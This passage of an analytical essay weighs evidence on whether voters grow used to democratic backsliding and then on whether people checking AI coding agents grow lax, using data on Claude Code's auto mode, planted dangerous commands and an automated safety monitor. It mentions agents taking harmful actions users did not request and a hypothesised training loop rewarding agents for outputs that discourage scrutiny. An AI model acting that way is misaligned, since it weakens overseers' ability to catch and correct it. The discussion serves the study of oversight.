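One group read about the acts in this order and another in reverse. A third read them in a mixed sequence that began with rule by executive order. The comparison group read about a governor whose actions were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

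People punished the undemocratic governors sooner. In a given period, they were on average 37 per cent more likely than the comparison group to turn to recall if the acts grew more severe, 43 per cent if the order was mixed, and 81 per cent if the worst act came first. The gaps varied between periods.

A mild start therefore delayed votes to recall the governor. After one act, 30 per cent of the people who began with the mildest act had voted for recall, compared with 52 per cent of those who began with the most severe. After two acts, the figures were 46 and 68 per cent. By the sixth act, the gap had closed. Whatever the order of the acts, 18 to 19 per cent of people never voted for recall, compared with 40 per cent in the comparison group.

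By then, all three groups had read about the same six acts. If a gradual build-up had dulled people's reactions, more of those who saw the acts grow steadily worse should have reached the end without voting for recall, but they did not. Yeung suggests that some people may add up what a governor has done and vote for recall once the total passes their limit. That would explain both the quick reaction to a severe start and the equal final figures. Creeping normality would require people to judge each act only against the last one, which someone keeping a running total does not do.

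Steady escalation was also not clearly better for the governor than the mixed order. Although the mixed order began with a more serious act, the recall rate under steady escalation was only 4.4 per cent lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.355). Yeung had predicted that escalation would work best. It may still have a small advantage, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 per cent lower to 5 per cent higher.

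A delay may be enough for a real leader. In Luo and Przeworski's model, a leader uses early attacks on democracy to become harder to remove. In this experiment, however, voters could still hold a recall after the governor had attacked the election commission.

The high recall figures also somewhat overstate how strongly people reacted to undemocratic acts. About 60 per cent of the comparison group voted at some point to remove a governor who shared their politics and had done nothing undemocratic. Voting out an imaginary governor is easy, and the survey gave people six chances to do it. The undemocratic acts added about 21 percentage points to the share who ever voted for recall.

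The experiment took minutes, so it could not show whether people get used to a government over years. It had no quiet months between abuses, no rival candidate and no speeches justifying each act. The acts also escalated only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in the earlier survey rated the harm of the mildest act at 50 on average and the worst at 68. A rise from trivial to outrageous acts over ten years might still dull people's reactions.

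### Seeing where a step leads

Some early steps do little harm until somebody uses them. Clayton (2022), in *The Public’s Response to Democratic Backsliding*, told 2,914 Americans about a law in another state that let the legislature review the counting of ballots and accept or reject the result. The law was based on a bill that Arizona legislators had introduced that year. Some people read only about the law. Others also read that the party that had passed it then lost its majority, alleged fraud with very little evidence, and used the law to reject the result and call a new election.

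Among people who read only about the law, 64.8 per cent saw a threat to democracy, compared with 75.1 per cent of those who read the whole story. Support was 44.5 per cent in the first group and about a third in the second. The difference comes from a lack of foresight. The participants were reading about the law for the first time, so they had no chance to get used to it.

The ten-point gap is also fairly small. Nearly two thirds of people saw danger in a dull piece of election law before anyone had misused it. Some of them may see danger in any measure, though, because 43.8 per cent of a control group saw a threat in one that Clayton had chosen as a harmless example.

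A good excuse for the law affected people's views more than not knowing what came next. In a second experiment, with 2,694 people, some read a statement from a sponsor of the law saying that it would strengthen democracy by preventing fraud. In this group, 53 per cent saw a threat, compared with 68 per cent of people who read no excuse. Among people who read an excuse about protecting voting rights, 55 per cent did. Democrats were slightly more supportive of the law when its sponsor talked about fraud, although Clayton had expected them to prefer the voting-rights version.

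Party mattered even more. Support for the law was 32 to 42 points higher when people's own party had passed it. In the first experiment, more than half of Republicans and nearly half of Democrats supported even rejecting the election result if their own party did it.

This is much gloomier than Yeung's result, although the two researchers surveyed the same country within eighteen months. The most likely reason is that Clayton's story put the parties in direct competition. Rejecting the election kept the other party from taking control, whereas removing the governor in Yeung's study did not explicitly put anyone else in office.

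*How Ordinary Citizens Detect and Evaluate Democratic Regression* describes a similar experiment with made-up newspaper articles in Britain, the United States, Germany, Denmark and Spain. The articles reported small changes for the worse in elections, civil liberties or the rule of law. In very preliminary results, respondents were best at noticing the changes to elections, and were less likely to notice or disapprove of a change when leaders justified it in terms of the respondents' own political views.

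These results came before the main analysis and are weak evidence on their own, but they agree with Clayton's. If they hold up, they provide a simple explanation for why voters might tolerate the capture of a court for years. Many may never have seen it as an attack on democracy, in which case they had no initial alarm that could fade over time.

### Other reasons to put up with it

Citizens may also ignore an abuse because they think their democracy is safe. In *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, Frederiksen used data from 43 countries and found that citizens punish governments for breaking democratic rules in young democracies but not in old ones. He thinks people in old democracies have seen others deal with such threats, trust the authorities more, and come to believe that backsliding "would not happen here".

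That is a kind of habit, but people have got used to safety, and they are confident because they have never seen their democracy fail. Frederiksen also mentions that people in old democracies form rigid attachments to parties, which could produce the same pattern without any complacency.

Voters may instead see the abuse and dislike it, but accept it to get something they want more. Graham and Svolik tested this in 2020 by asking people to choose between imaginary candidates, sometimes an undemocratic one from their own side and a democratic opponent. According to Yeung, they concluded that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when they vote, and that fewer do so as polarisation grows. Undemocratic candidates lost votes, but not many when party or policy was at stake. In later experiments that Yeung reviews, Frederiksen found that partisans can recognise undemocratic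 behaviour by their own side, but that this often does not change their vote.

People who make this trade may mind the abuse as much as ever. If a Republican prefers an undemocratic Republican to a democratic Democrat, we can tell how she ranks party and democracy, but not whether she dislikes the abuse less than she used to.

Finally, people may object to losing their rights but be unable to act together. Clayton summarises a 1997 model by the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which citizens can restrain a leader only if they agree on which rights are fundamental and on when the leader has violated them. If they disagree, the leader can take rights away without losing power. Someone who protests alone is unlikely to achieve much and may lose their job.

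All these explanations predict that, in an ordinary year, the government does something undemocratic and most people carry on. They differ on what would happen if something else changed.

| Why people acquiesce | What we should then see | What acclimatisation predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They think democracy is safe | People who have seen democracy weakened punish the next abuse more | They punish it less |
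| They value party or policy more | They desert the leader once a rival offers similar policies | They stay unconcerned about the abuse, whoever the rival is |
| They believe the leader's excuse | The excuse works the first time they hear it, and alarm returns if they stop believing it | Alarm fades with exposure, even without an excuse |
| They can't act together | They object in private all along, and act once they see that others will | They object less in private too |

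### Do people mind the same act less over time?

The most direct way to test whether voters get used to democratic erosion is to ask about the same act over many years. Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024), in *It's Not Just Trump*, used surveys in which Americans were asked whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress, a question repeated seven times between 2006 and 2021. On average, about 11 per cent said yes when the other party held the presidency, and about 27 per cent when their own party did.

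Agreement depended mainly on who was president, rather than rising in both parties as it should have if Americans had been getting used to the idea. It was highest among Republicans late in Donald Trump's first term, but neither party was consistently more tolerant over the whole period.

Littvay and colleagues also ran their own surveys in August 2020, under Trump, and December 2021, under Joe Biden. They asked about sixteen departures from democratic norms, from enlarging the Supreme Court to banning protests. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Sixteen months is very little time for people to get used to so many departures, and getting used to them would not explain why Republican support fell. The change of president explains both shifts.

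In one exception, Republicans became even more willing to accept candidates who reject election results, although their party had lost the presidency. This could be normalisation, but Trump had spent the intervening year saying that the 2020 election was stolen, so his supporters may simply have believed him.

Surveys that follow the same people over time also suggest that support for democratic norms shifts easily. Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* reports that only 8 per cent of Americans supported these norms consistently across several surveys, once the questions included unilateral action by the president. Few were consistently authoritarian either.

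Voters' opposition to undemocratic acts is steadier when the party in power doesn't change. Researchers interviewed about 1,000 Americans a week from September 2022 to October 2023, asking about acts such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party, according to Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don’t* (2024). One of the researchers, Yphtach Lelkes, calls opposition to such acts "remarkably stable" in ScienceBlog's account of the same study. But most respondents were judging the acts in the abstract, and a year is a short time for people to get used to such acts.

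Americans have had time to get used to mid-decade redistricting since 2025, but their approval of it has fallen. Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts outside the normal ten-year cycle, California Democrats responded by redrawing theirs, and many other states followed or seriously debated it. Bright Line Watch, a group that regularly surveys political scientists and the public, reports in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) that approval of this kind of redistricting fell from 30 per cent in September 2025 to 20 per cent in July 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 52 to 34 per cent, while Democratic approval stayed low.

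So people became less tolerant of the practice as it spread and became more familiar. Republicans may have liked it less out of self-interest rather than principle, because Democrats had started doing it too.

Bright Line Watch also repeated questions from 2019 about tactics that are legal but break with established norms, and found that support had fallen in both parties. Far fewer Republicans now thought it appropriate for the Justice Department to investigate political opponents, even though Trump's administration had prosecuted the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. We would not expect that drop if Republicans were getting used to such tactics or following their party.

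The evidence from people's memories is more mixed. In 2024, Democrats rated American democracy at 62 out of 100 on average. In July 2026, Democrats remembered the 2024 level as 52 and rated the present at 50, so they recalled a fall of two points instead of twelve. This looks like personal amnesia, but Bright Line Watch compared different samples of Democrats, and it thinks Trump's victory in 2024 coloured their memory of that year. Democrats also now rate 2020, during Trump's first term, at 60, although they rated it at 52 at the time. If people simply adjusted their memories towards the present, the rating for 2020 should have moved closer to 50 as well.

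The political scientists' ratings in the survey present the same problem. Their average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. Conditions may have improved, or the experts may have begun to get used to the decline. The second explanation is less likely because their opinion of mid-decade redistricting had not changed and their views on the 2019 tactics had barely moved.

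Two thirds of Americans surveyed by CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, also said that US democracy was weakening each year. They would have trouble saying this if they had forgotten what it was like before.

### Poland, Turkey and Hungary

Elections are a rougher test, but they have real consequences. If voters accepted democratic erosion mainly because they got used to it, they should punish a government less the longer the erosion has gone on.

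Yeung recounts that Polish voters re-elected President Duda, an ally of PiS, in 2020, then removed PiS from power in 2023 with a record turnout. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they had got used to democratic erosion. Turkey fits acclimatisation better, because voters in Istanbul voted against Erdoğan's party in the 2019 mayoral election, but he won the presidential election in 2023. However, the two results are hard to compare, since the 2019 vote was only in Istanbul and the 2023 vote was national.

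Living with erosion may even make some people more willing to resist it. *Democracy I like* reports an experiment in Germany and Poland in which Poles who were dissatisfied with the state of their democracy were more likely to punish undemocratic acts. People who had come to see the changes as normal would presumably have had less reason to be dissatisfied.

Hungary is the harder case for anyone who doubts acclimatisation, because voters re-elected Fidesz three times. But on 12 April 2026, after sixteen years of Fidesz government, they gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party 53 per cent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz's share fell from 54 to 39 per cent. European Pravda's *What led Orbán to the defeat and why autocracies are fragile* (2026), which presents an analysis by László Bruszt of the Central European University, treats the result, like the defeat of PiS, as a sign that such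 governments may be more fragile than they appear.

Young Hungarians who had known only Orbán's government should have been the most used to it. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes tens of thousands of young people celebrating in the streets on election night, many of them too young to remember anyone else in charge. They were not a representative sample, and some other young Hungarians were no doubt disappointed by the result, but if generational amnesia were strong, fewer people should have been celebrating.

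Magyar's politics fit the idea that voters had been trading democracy for other things. He was a nationalist, right-of-centre former Fidesz official. Review of Democracy's *Beating Orbán from the Inside* (2026) argues that he beat Orbán by being a version of him without the corruption and the closeness to Moscow, and so reached people liberal opponents had failed to reach in sixteen years. In 2026, unlike in 2022, a conservative voter could remove Orbán without giving up conservative government.

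Magyar also gave people a way to act together. According to the *Journal of Democracy*, earlier opposition coalitions rarely campaigned outside the major cities, and in 2022 Orbán won 88 of the 106 constituencies. The campaigners at D-Hub report in *Breaking the Spell* (2026) that Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages and that Tisza had over 2,500 local groups.

Ésik thinks this mattered most in the countryside, where local party bosses had power over jobs and people discussed politics only with those closest to them. He describes voters who had kept their faces blank discovering that their neighbours held the same grudge. Once Tisza signs appeared in ordinary people's windows, they no longer felt alone.

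Ésik is a democracy activist as well as a lawyer, and nobody measured the feelings behind the blank faces. The polls provide some evidence for his account, though. The firm Medián had tracked rising support for Tisza for months, so many people would tell a pollster what they might not tell a neighbour. Ésik says he and many other observers didn't dare to believe the polls because, after repeated defeats, they expected Fidesz to win. They had got used to losing, which can discourage people from trying, but they still wanted Orbán gone.

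He also argues that Orbán kept most of his base and that formerly passive citizens outvoted it. The official results only partly support this. Fidesz's list votes fell by roughly 600,000, from about 3.06 million in 2022 to just under 2.5 million in 2026. Turnout rose by 9.4 percentage points to 79 per cent, adding about 760,000 voters. A voter who switches parties changes the gap between them by two votes, and a new voter changes it by one. If everyone who left Fidesz and every new voter chose Tisza, the former Fidesz voters changed the gap by about 1.2 million votes and the new voters by about 760,000. These are net figures, and only a survey of individual voters could show how people changed their votes.

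Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) and Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?* both emphasise economic discontent, so the result does not show that Hungarians voted to rescue their courts. Ésik notes that Hungary had the highest inflation in the EU for two years and that growth had stalled. Social Europe's *Orbán’s propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* (2026) points out that Tisza campaigned on prices, public services and corruption, where the government's account could not override people's own experience. Independent journalists also helped. Review of Democracy's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (2026) credits reader-funded news outlets with much of the reporting that the captured public broadcaster should have done.

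Many Hungarians may therefore have been used to politicised courts and voted the government out over food prices. Chatham House warns that Orbán's way of governing may outlast him, because it rested on a deeply rooted preference for a strong state and a suspicion of outside constraints. But if those attitudes are so deeply rooted, they probably helped Orbán build his system, and living under it can't have created them.

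The new government offers a better test. D-Hub says that Tisza has moved fast to reshape the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the media, sometimes controversially, and that 68 per cent of people support it. Researchers could ask former Fidesz voters how they feel when Magyar does something to the courts that closely resembles what Orbán did. They should not mind much if sixteen years made such things seem normal, but they should be angry if they had accepted them out of loyalty to Orbán. Tisza supporters' answers would be less informative, because they might approve out of loyalty, habit or a reasonable belief that the courts need repair.

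### Near misses

A democracy can also come close to failing and recover. In *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, Abels, Huttunen and colleagues (2024) study such near misses using Rasmussen's model of drift towards an unseen safety boundary. In their version, politicians push democracy towards the boundary by testing the limits of their power, while courts, parliament, the media and civil society protect it. Violations weaken these protections without visible damage, and when enough of these protections fail, the change can be sudden and very hard to reverse.

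Their cases come from Finland, Britain, Spain, Colombia, Sri Lanka and South Korea. In Finland, the nationalist Lapua Movement intimidated and kidnapped communist politicians in the early 1930s, while the president and parts of the army sympathised. In 1932 its supporters gathered at Mäntsälä and threatened violence unless they got a new government. Key officers refused to join them, and judges imposed harsh sentences. Conservatives who had gained votes from the movement began to see it as a danger to themselves.

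Abels and colleagues conclude that political elites drove the erosion in every case by violating norms, and that politicians and the public influenced each other. A politician who breaks a norm signals that breaking it is acceptable, and supporters who approve make the next violation safer. Getting used to violations could strengthen this cycle but isn't necessary for it, since supporters may approve of the first violation as much as the tenth.

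Several of the cases are also unlike the backsliding in Hungary or Poland. The Lapua Movement and Oswald Mosley's British fascists were never in government, and both lost ground after open threats or violence. In Spain in 1981, two hundred civil guards interrupted the election of a prime minister. These cases suggest that people defend democracy when the threat is unmistakable, as many of Yeung's respondents did when the worst act came first. They are weaker evidence of how people respond when an elected leader takes care to keep the threat ambiguous. Because Abels and colleagues chose countries that recovered, with Chile's collapse in 1973 as the one contrast, they can't show which defences led to the recovery.

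They propose using behavioural science to make norm violations by politicians rarer or less severe, which would slow the drift, and to strengthen the layers of protection against misinformation, populism and polarisation. They also point out a weakness that is harder to fix, which is that no institution monitors all the layers at once and notices when several are weakening.

Clayton's first experiment suggests one inexpensive intervention, telling people early what a law could make possible. This warning could help people who had not thought that far ahead, but it would do little for those who already see what the law could lead to and are glad their own party passed it.

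## How does human checking change as people get used to AI agents?

Coding agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running commands and editing files, provide one of the few settings in which researchers can measure how people's checking changes with experience. Voters judge a government every few years, but a programmer may have to judge dozens or hundreds of an agent's actions in a day, and the software can log each decision.

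The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, users had to approve its commands and file changes by default. New sessions now normally start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews its actions instead.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the new default as both a safety improvement and a way to leave the company's models running for hours on large tasks. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes).

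### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned off manual approval completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

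Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience with agents, they move from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action. It thinks such a rule would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and in another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had the help they needed or had changed their minds about the task. A user can steer an agent closely towards the result she wants without looking at the commands it runs. Experienced users may also give agents harder tasks, which need more steering.

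The rise in automatic approval may also have causes other than fading attention. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they would have preferred on the first day. People who disliked the agent and gave it up never reached 750 sessions, so they are missing from the data on experienced users. Some of the extra trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

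Independent researchers have found a similar drift in open-source software. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

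Yu and colleagues favour habituation, the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring, as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who only trusted the agents more would have approved more code but inspected it as closely as before. I find this unconvincing, because reviewers often comment to point out problems, and better code would give them fewer problems to point out. The study did not measure code quality directly, and all four main agents were updated during 2025. A better argument for habituation is that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers at the same time.

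Approval rates alone can't show how carefully people check an agent's actions. Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97 per cent according to the August announcement. Rates that high are compatible with careful checking, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

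The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people read plans but click through prompts by reflex. The contrast does show that users haven't stopped exercising judgement altogether. However, people can reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same kind of care.

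Many users had also found ways to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Someone who turns prompts off because they are a nuisance has decided they aren't worth the trouble. That may be a mistake, but it is different from no longer noticing the prompts.

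### What the testers missed

Planting a dangerous command tests human checking better than measuring approval rates, because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

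The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. From the published figures, it is possible to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
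| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands that the check missed.

Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers' decline is the clearest sign of acclimatisation in the Claude Code data, and it happened within a single session rather than over years.

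But fading attention explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept blocking commands at their early rate of 17 per cent, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and still missed 874. On that estimate, fading attention accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 per cent. In the longest sessions, people missed about 95 of every 100 commands, and they would still have missed 83 at their early rate.

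This estimate covers only what happened during the session. Testers who had clicked through thousands of prompts in earlier jobs may already have been used to them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one was random, so testers in longer sessions may have differed in other ways or just been tired. The testers also had less reason to worry about damage than a developer at work, because they weren't working on their own projects.

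Other research suggests that people might miss so much from the start partly because prompts can be hard to understand. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of permission decisions, points out that developers have to assess both the consequences of an operation and whether it fits the task they delegated. But according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), prompts show the command rather than its effect on the user's files. Of the 290 reports of trouble it examined, uninformative prompts contributed to 31, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking permission.

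Developers may also check the finished code more closely than the actions an agent takes along the way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do harm that doesn't show in the code, such as deleting data. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents. The sample was not representative, but it gives little reason to think that knowing about the danger is enough to make developers check closely.

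People may check less because agents produce too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees who skip most of it lack the time to read it all, whether or not their attention has faded.

People also defer to an agent without long exposure to it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with the help of a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. When asked to justify what they had done, only 15 per cent mentioned the agent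 in any of their answers. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable, but the analysts let it settle most of these choices within a single assignment.

### Why it is hard to watch a machine that works

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied people's tendency to monitor automated systems too little in aviation and industry, particularly when other work competes for their attention. They call this automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found it in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

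Complacency and habituation can look the same to an observer, but complacency depends heavily on what else a person is doing. A developer working on a difficult problem might approve a dangerous command without careful checking on her first day with an agent. If so, giving her a new agent or a week's holiday would help less than letting her review the command when she isn't busy with something else.

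*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why automation makes the remaining human work harder. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for rare failures and take over when one occurs.

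Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators who are made to write down the readings can still copy the numbers without taking them in.

Taking over is also harder for someone who has only been watching. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to step in without warning lacks that knowledge, and may also have lost skills through disuse. Bainbridge's irony is that a more advanced system can depend more on its operator while giving them less practice. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore require the greatest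 investment in operator training.

Claude Code's auto mode has a version of this problem. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't find another way forward, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then, the user may not have looked at a command for hours, and the agent has repeatedly tried to do things that the check blocked as unsafe.

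Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. For Claude Code, this may mean testing the finished program and looking at what changed instead of second-guessing every command.

### Better checking or a lower standard?

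Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps on those plans. As of December, Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the normal starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor on every plan. Users can switch back to manual approval, which the documentation suggests for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

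On a favourable reading, people replaced weak checking with better checking. Under the old arrangement, a human had to approve every command, but in the test the human let through more than six in seven of the dangerous ones. A rule requiring manual approval would have preserved a check that missed most dangerous commands.

A more critical reading is that Anthropic compared auto mode with human checking that had already deteriorated. In March the company wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand. It was meant mainly for people who had been skipping the prompts altogether, and for tasks where careful approval was not worth the effort. By August the company was asking whether auto mode was as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and was no longer comparing it with careful review. Anthropic still advised people to review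 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also designed the prompts that had worn people out. If a company asks users hundreds of questions a day and then cites their inattentive answers as a reason to stop asking, the questions themselves partly caused the failure. The study did not test people who saw only a few prompts, each with a plain explanation of what the command would do. They might have done much better than 13.6 per cent.

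On safety, though, the favourable reading has more support. The automated check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while testers who had just started a session caught about 17 per cent. Preventing the decline in testers' catch rate during a session would therefore have closed very little of the gap. To show that auto mode made people less safe, a critic would need evidence of reviewers who catch around nine in ten dangerous commands during ordinary work. Some engineers may manage that on systems they know well, but nobody in this study was working on such a system.

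The check's error rate is less certain than the 89 per cent suggests. In March Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The check blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so it didn't catch the others by blocking nearly everything.

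Data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

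The critical reading is more convincing about control than about safety. A person who approves each command, even badly, has some idea of what the agent is doing and regular chances to refuse. In auto mode she can still interrupt, inspect the results and change the settings, but she has to take the initiative. A count of blocked commands cannot measure whether she still understands enough to use those powers well.

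### Can people stay good at checking?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the understanding people need to check an agent's work will decline unless companies actively protect it. A user has to pursue her own goal while judging plans and actions that arrive faster than she can read them. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. As she thinks through less of the work herself, she becomes less able to spot mistakes.

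They also suggest that her lapses could shape the next version of the agent. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may reward agents for producing smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. The agent would then become easier to approve without becoming safer. This could happen without bad intent if developers mistake approval for evidence of careful checking.

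Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but don't show that it has happened. Their slogan only partly fits the Claude Code experiment. The testers' attention declined during a session, but they were already missing about 83 per cent of dangerous commands near the beginning. Most of those misses may have happened because people were never much good at this kind of oversight, at least with these prompts.

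The remedies they propose address both problems:

| Type of remedy | Examples | What it is meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what assumption an approval rests on | Accepting suggestions too readily |
| Fewer and better decisions | Clear limits on what the agent may do alone, related actions grouped for review, automatic checks where no judgement is needed | Fatigue and overload |
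| Measuring the checking | Tracking review times and rates of disagreement, planting known errors, auditing old decisions | A decline that nobody notices |
| Training | Regular work without AI, practice in evaluating its output, learning to recognise one's own lapses | Loss of skill and misplaced trust |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | Tiredness |
| Job design | Expert reviewers who don't benefit from approval and have no output targets | Pressure to say yes |

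Giving people fewer and better decisions to make looks like the most promising remedy for the failure in the Claude Code study, because it could help from the first prompt. Breaks and rotation address only the decline during a session, which accounted for few of the misses. Training seems less promising for prompts, since the 2010 review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the related tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook what it fails to flag. Training could still help people keep the knowledge they need to judge finished work.

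Planted errors measure what people actually catch, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. A company could insert harmless ones into daily work and give a reviewer a break when she missed them. However, Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Employers might also use the results to assess staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without checking any better.

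They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second point is weaker than the first, because experienced Claude Code users have already adapted by changing how they supervise. It is not known whether they catch more problems that way.

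In response to a second objection, Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs may not be enough, because tired people may not read them and a plausible explanation can itself encourage misplaced trust. They also argue that no one has yet shown that better-trained AI systems will make oversight unnecessary, and that approval from inattentive users is a poor signal for training them.

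The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to want some of the same protections. When the researchers asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers included limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its actions. Most of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. People may be less willing to accept Mitchell and colleagues' more burdensome remedies, because early evidence suggests that they dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

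## Do AI developers judge risk against a moving baseline?

A company that releases a coding agent takes a much larger risk than a programmer who approves the agent's commands each day. Before a release, the company may test whether the model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and then decide which safeguards it needs, such as filters that block dangerous answers or stronger protection against theft. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company needs a baseline to compare the model with.

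*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines for marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds, including a human expert, the world as it was in 2023, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. Marginal risk is generally easier to estimate than absolute risk, which is the total. Nobody has good statistics on catastrophes that are rare or have never happened, but a company can compare how well people perform a dangerous task with its model and without it. The result depends on what the people without the model are allowed to use.

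### With or without the AI that already exists

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls a baseline "pre-AI" if people have only the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if they can also use the most dangerous models already available. The same model could look alarming against a pre-AI baseline and harmless against a post-AI one. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and reports that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use.

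Williams and colleagues looked for policies that compare a model with competitors' models. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework, and at least six of these frameworks made the comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company and date of framework | What the company wrote | How other models count |
| --- | --- | --- |
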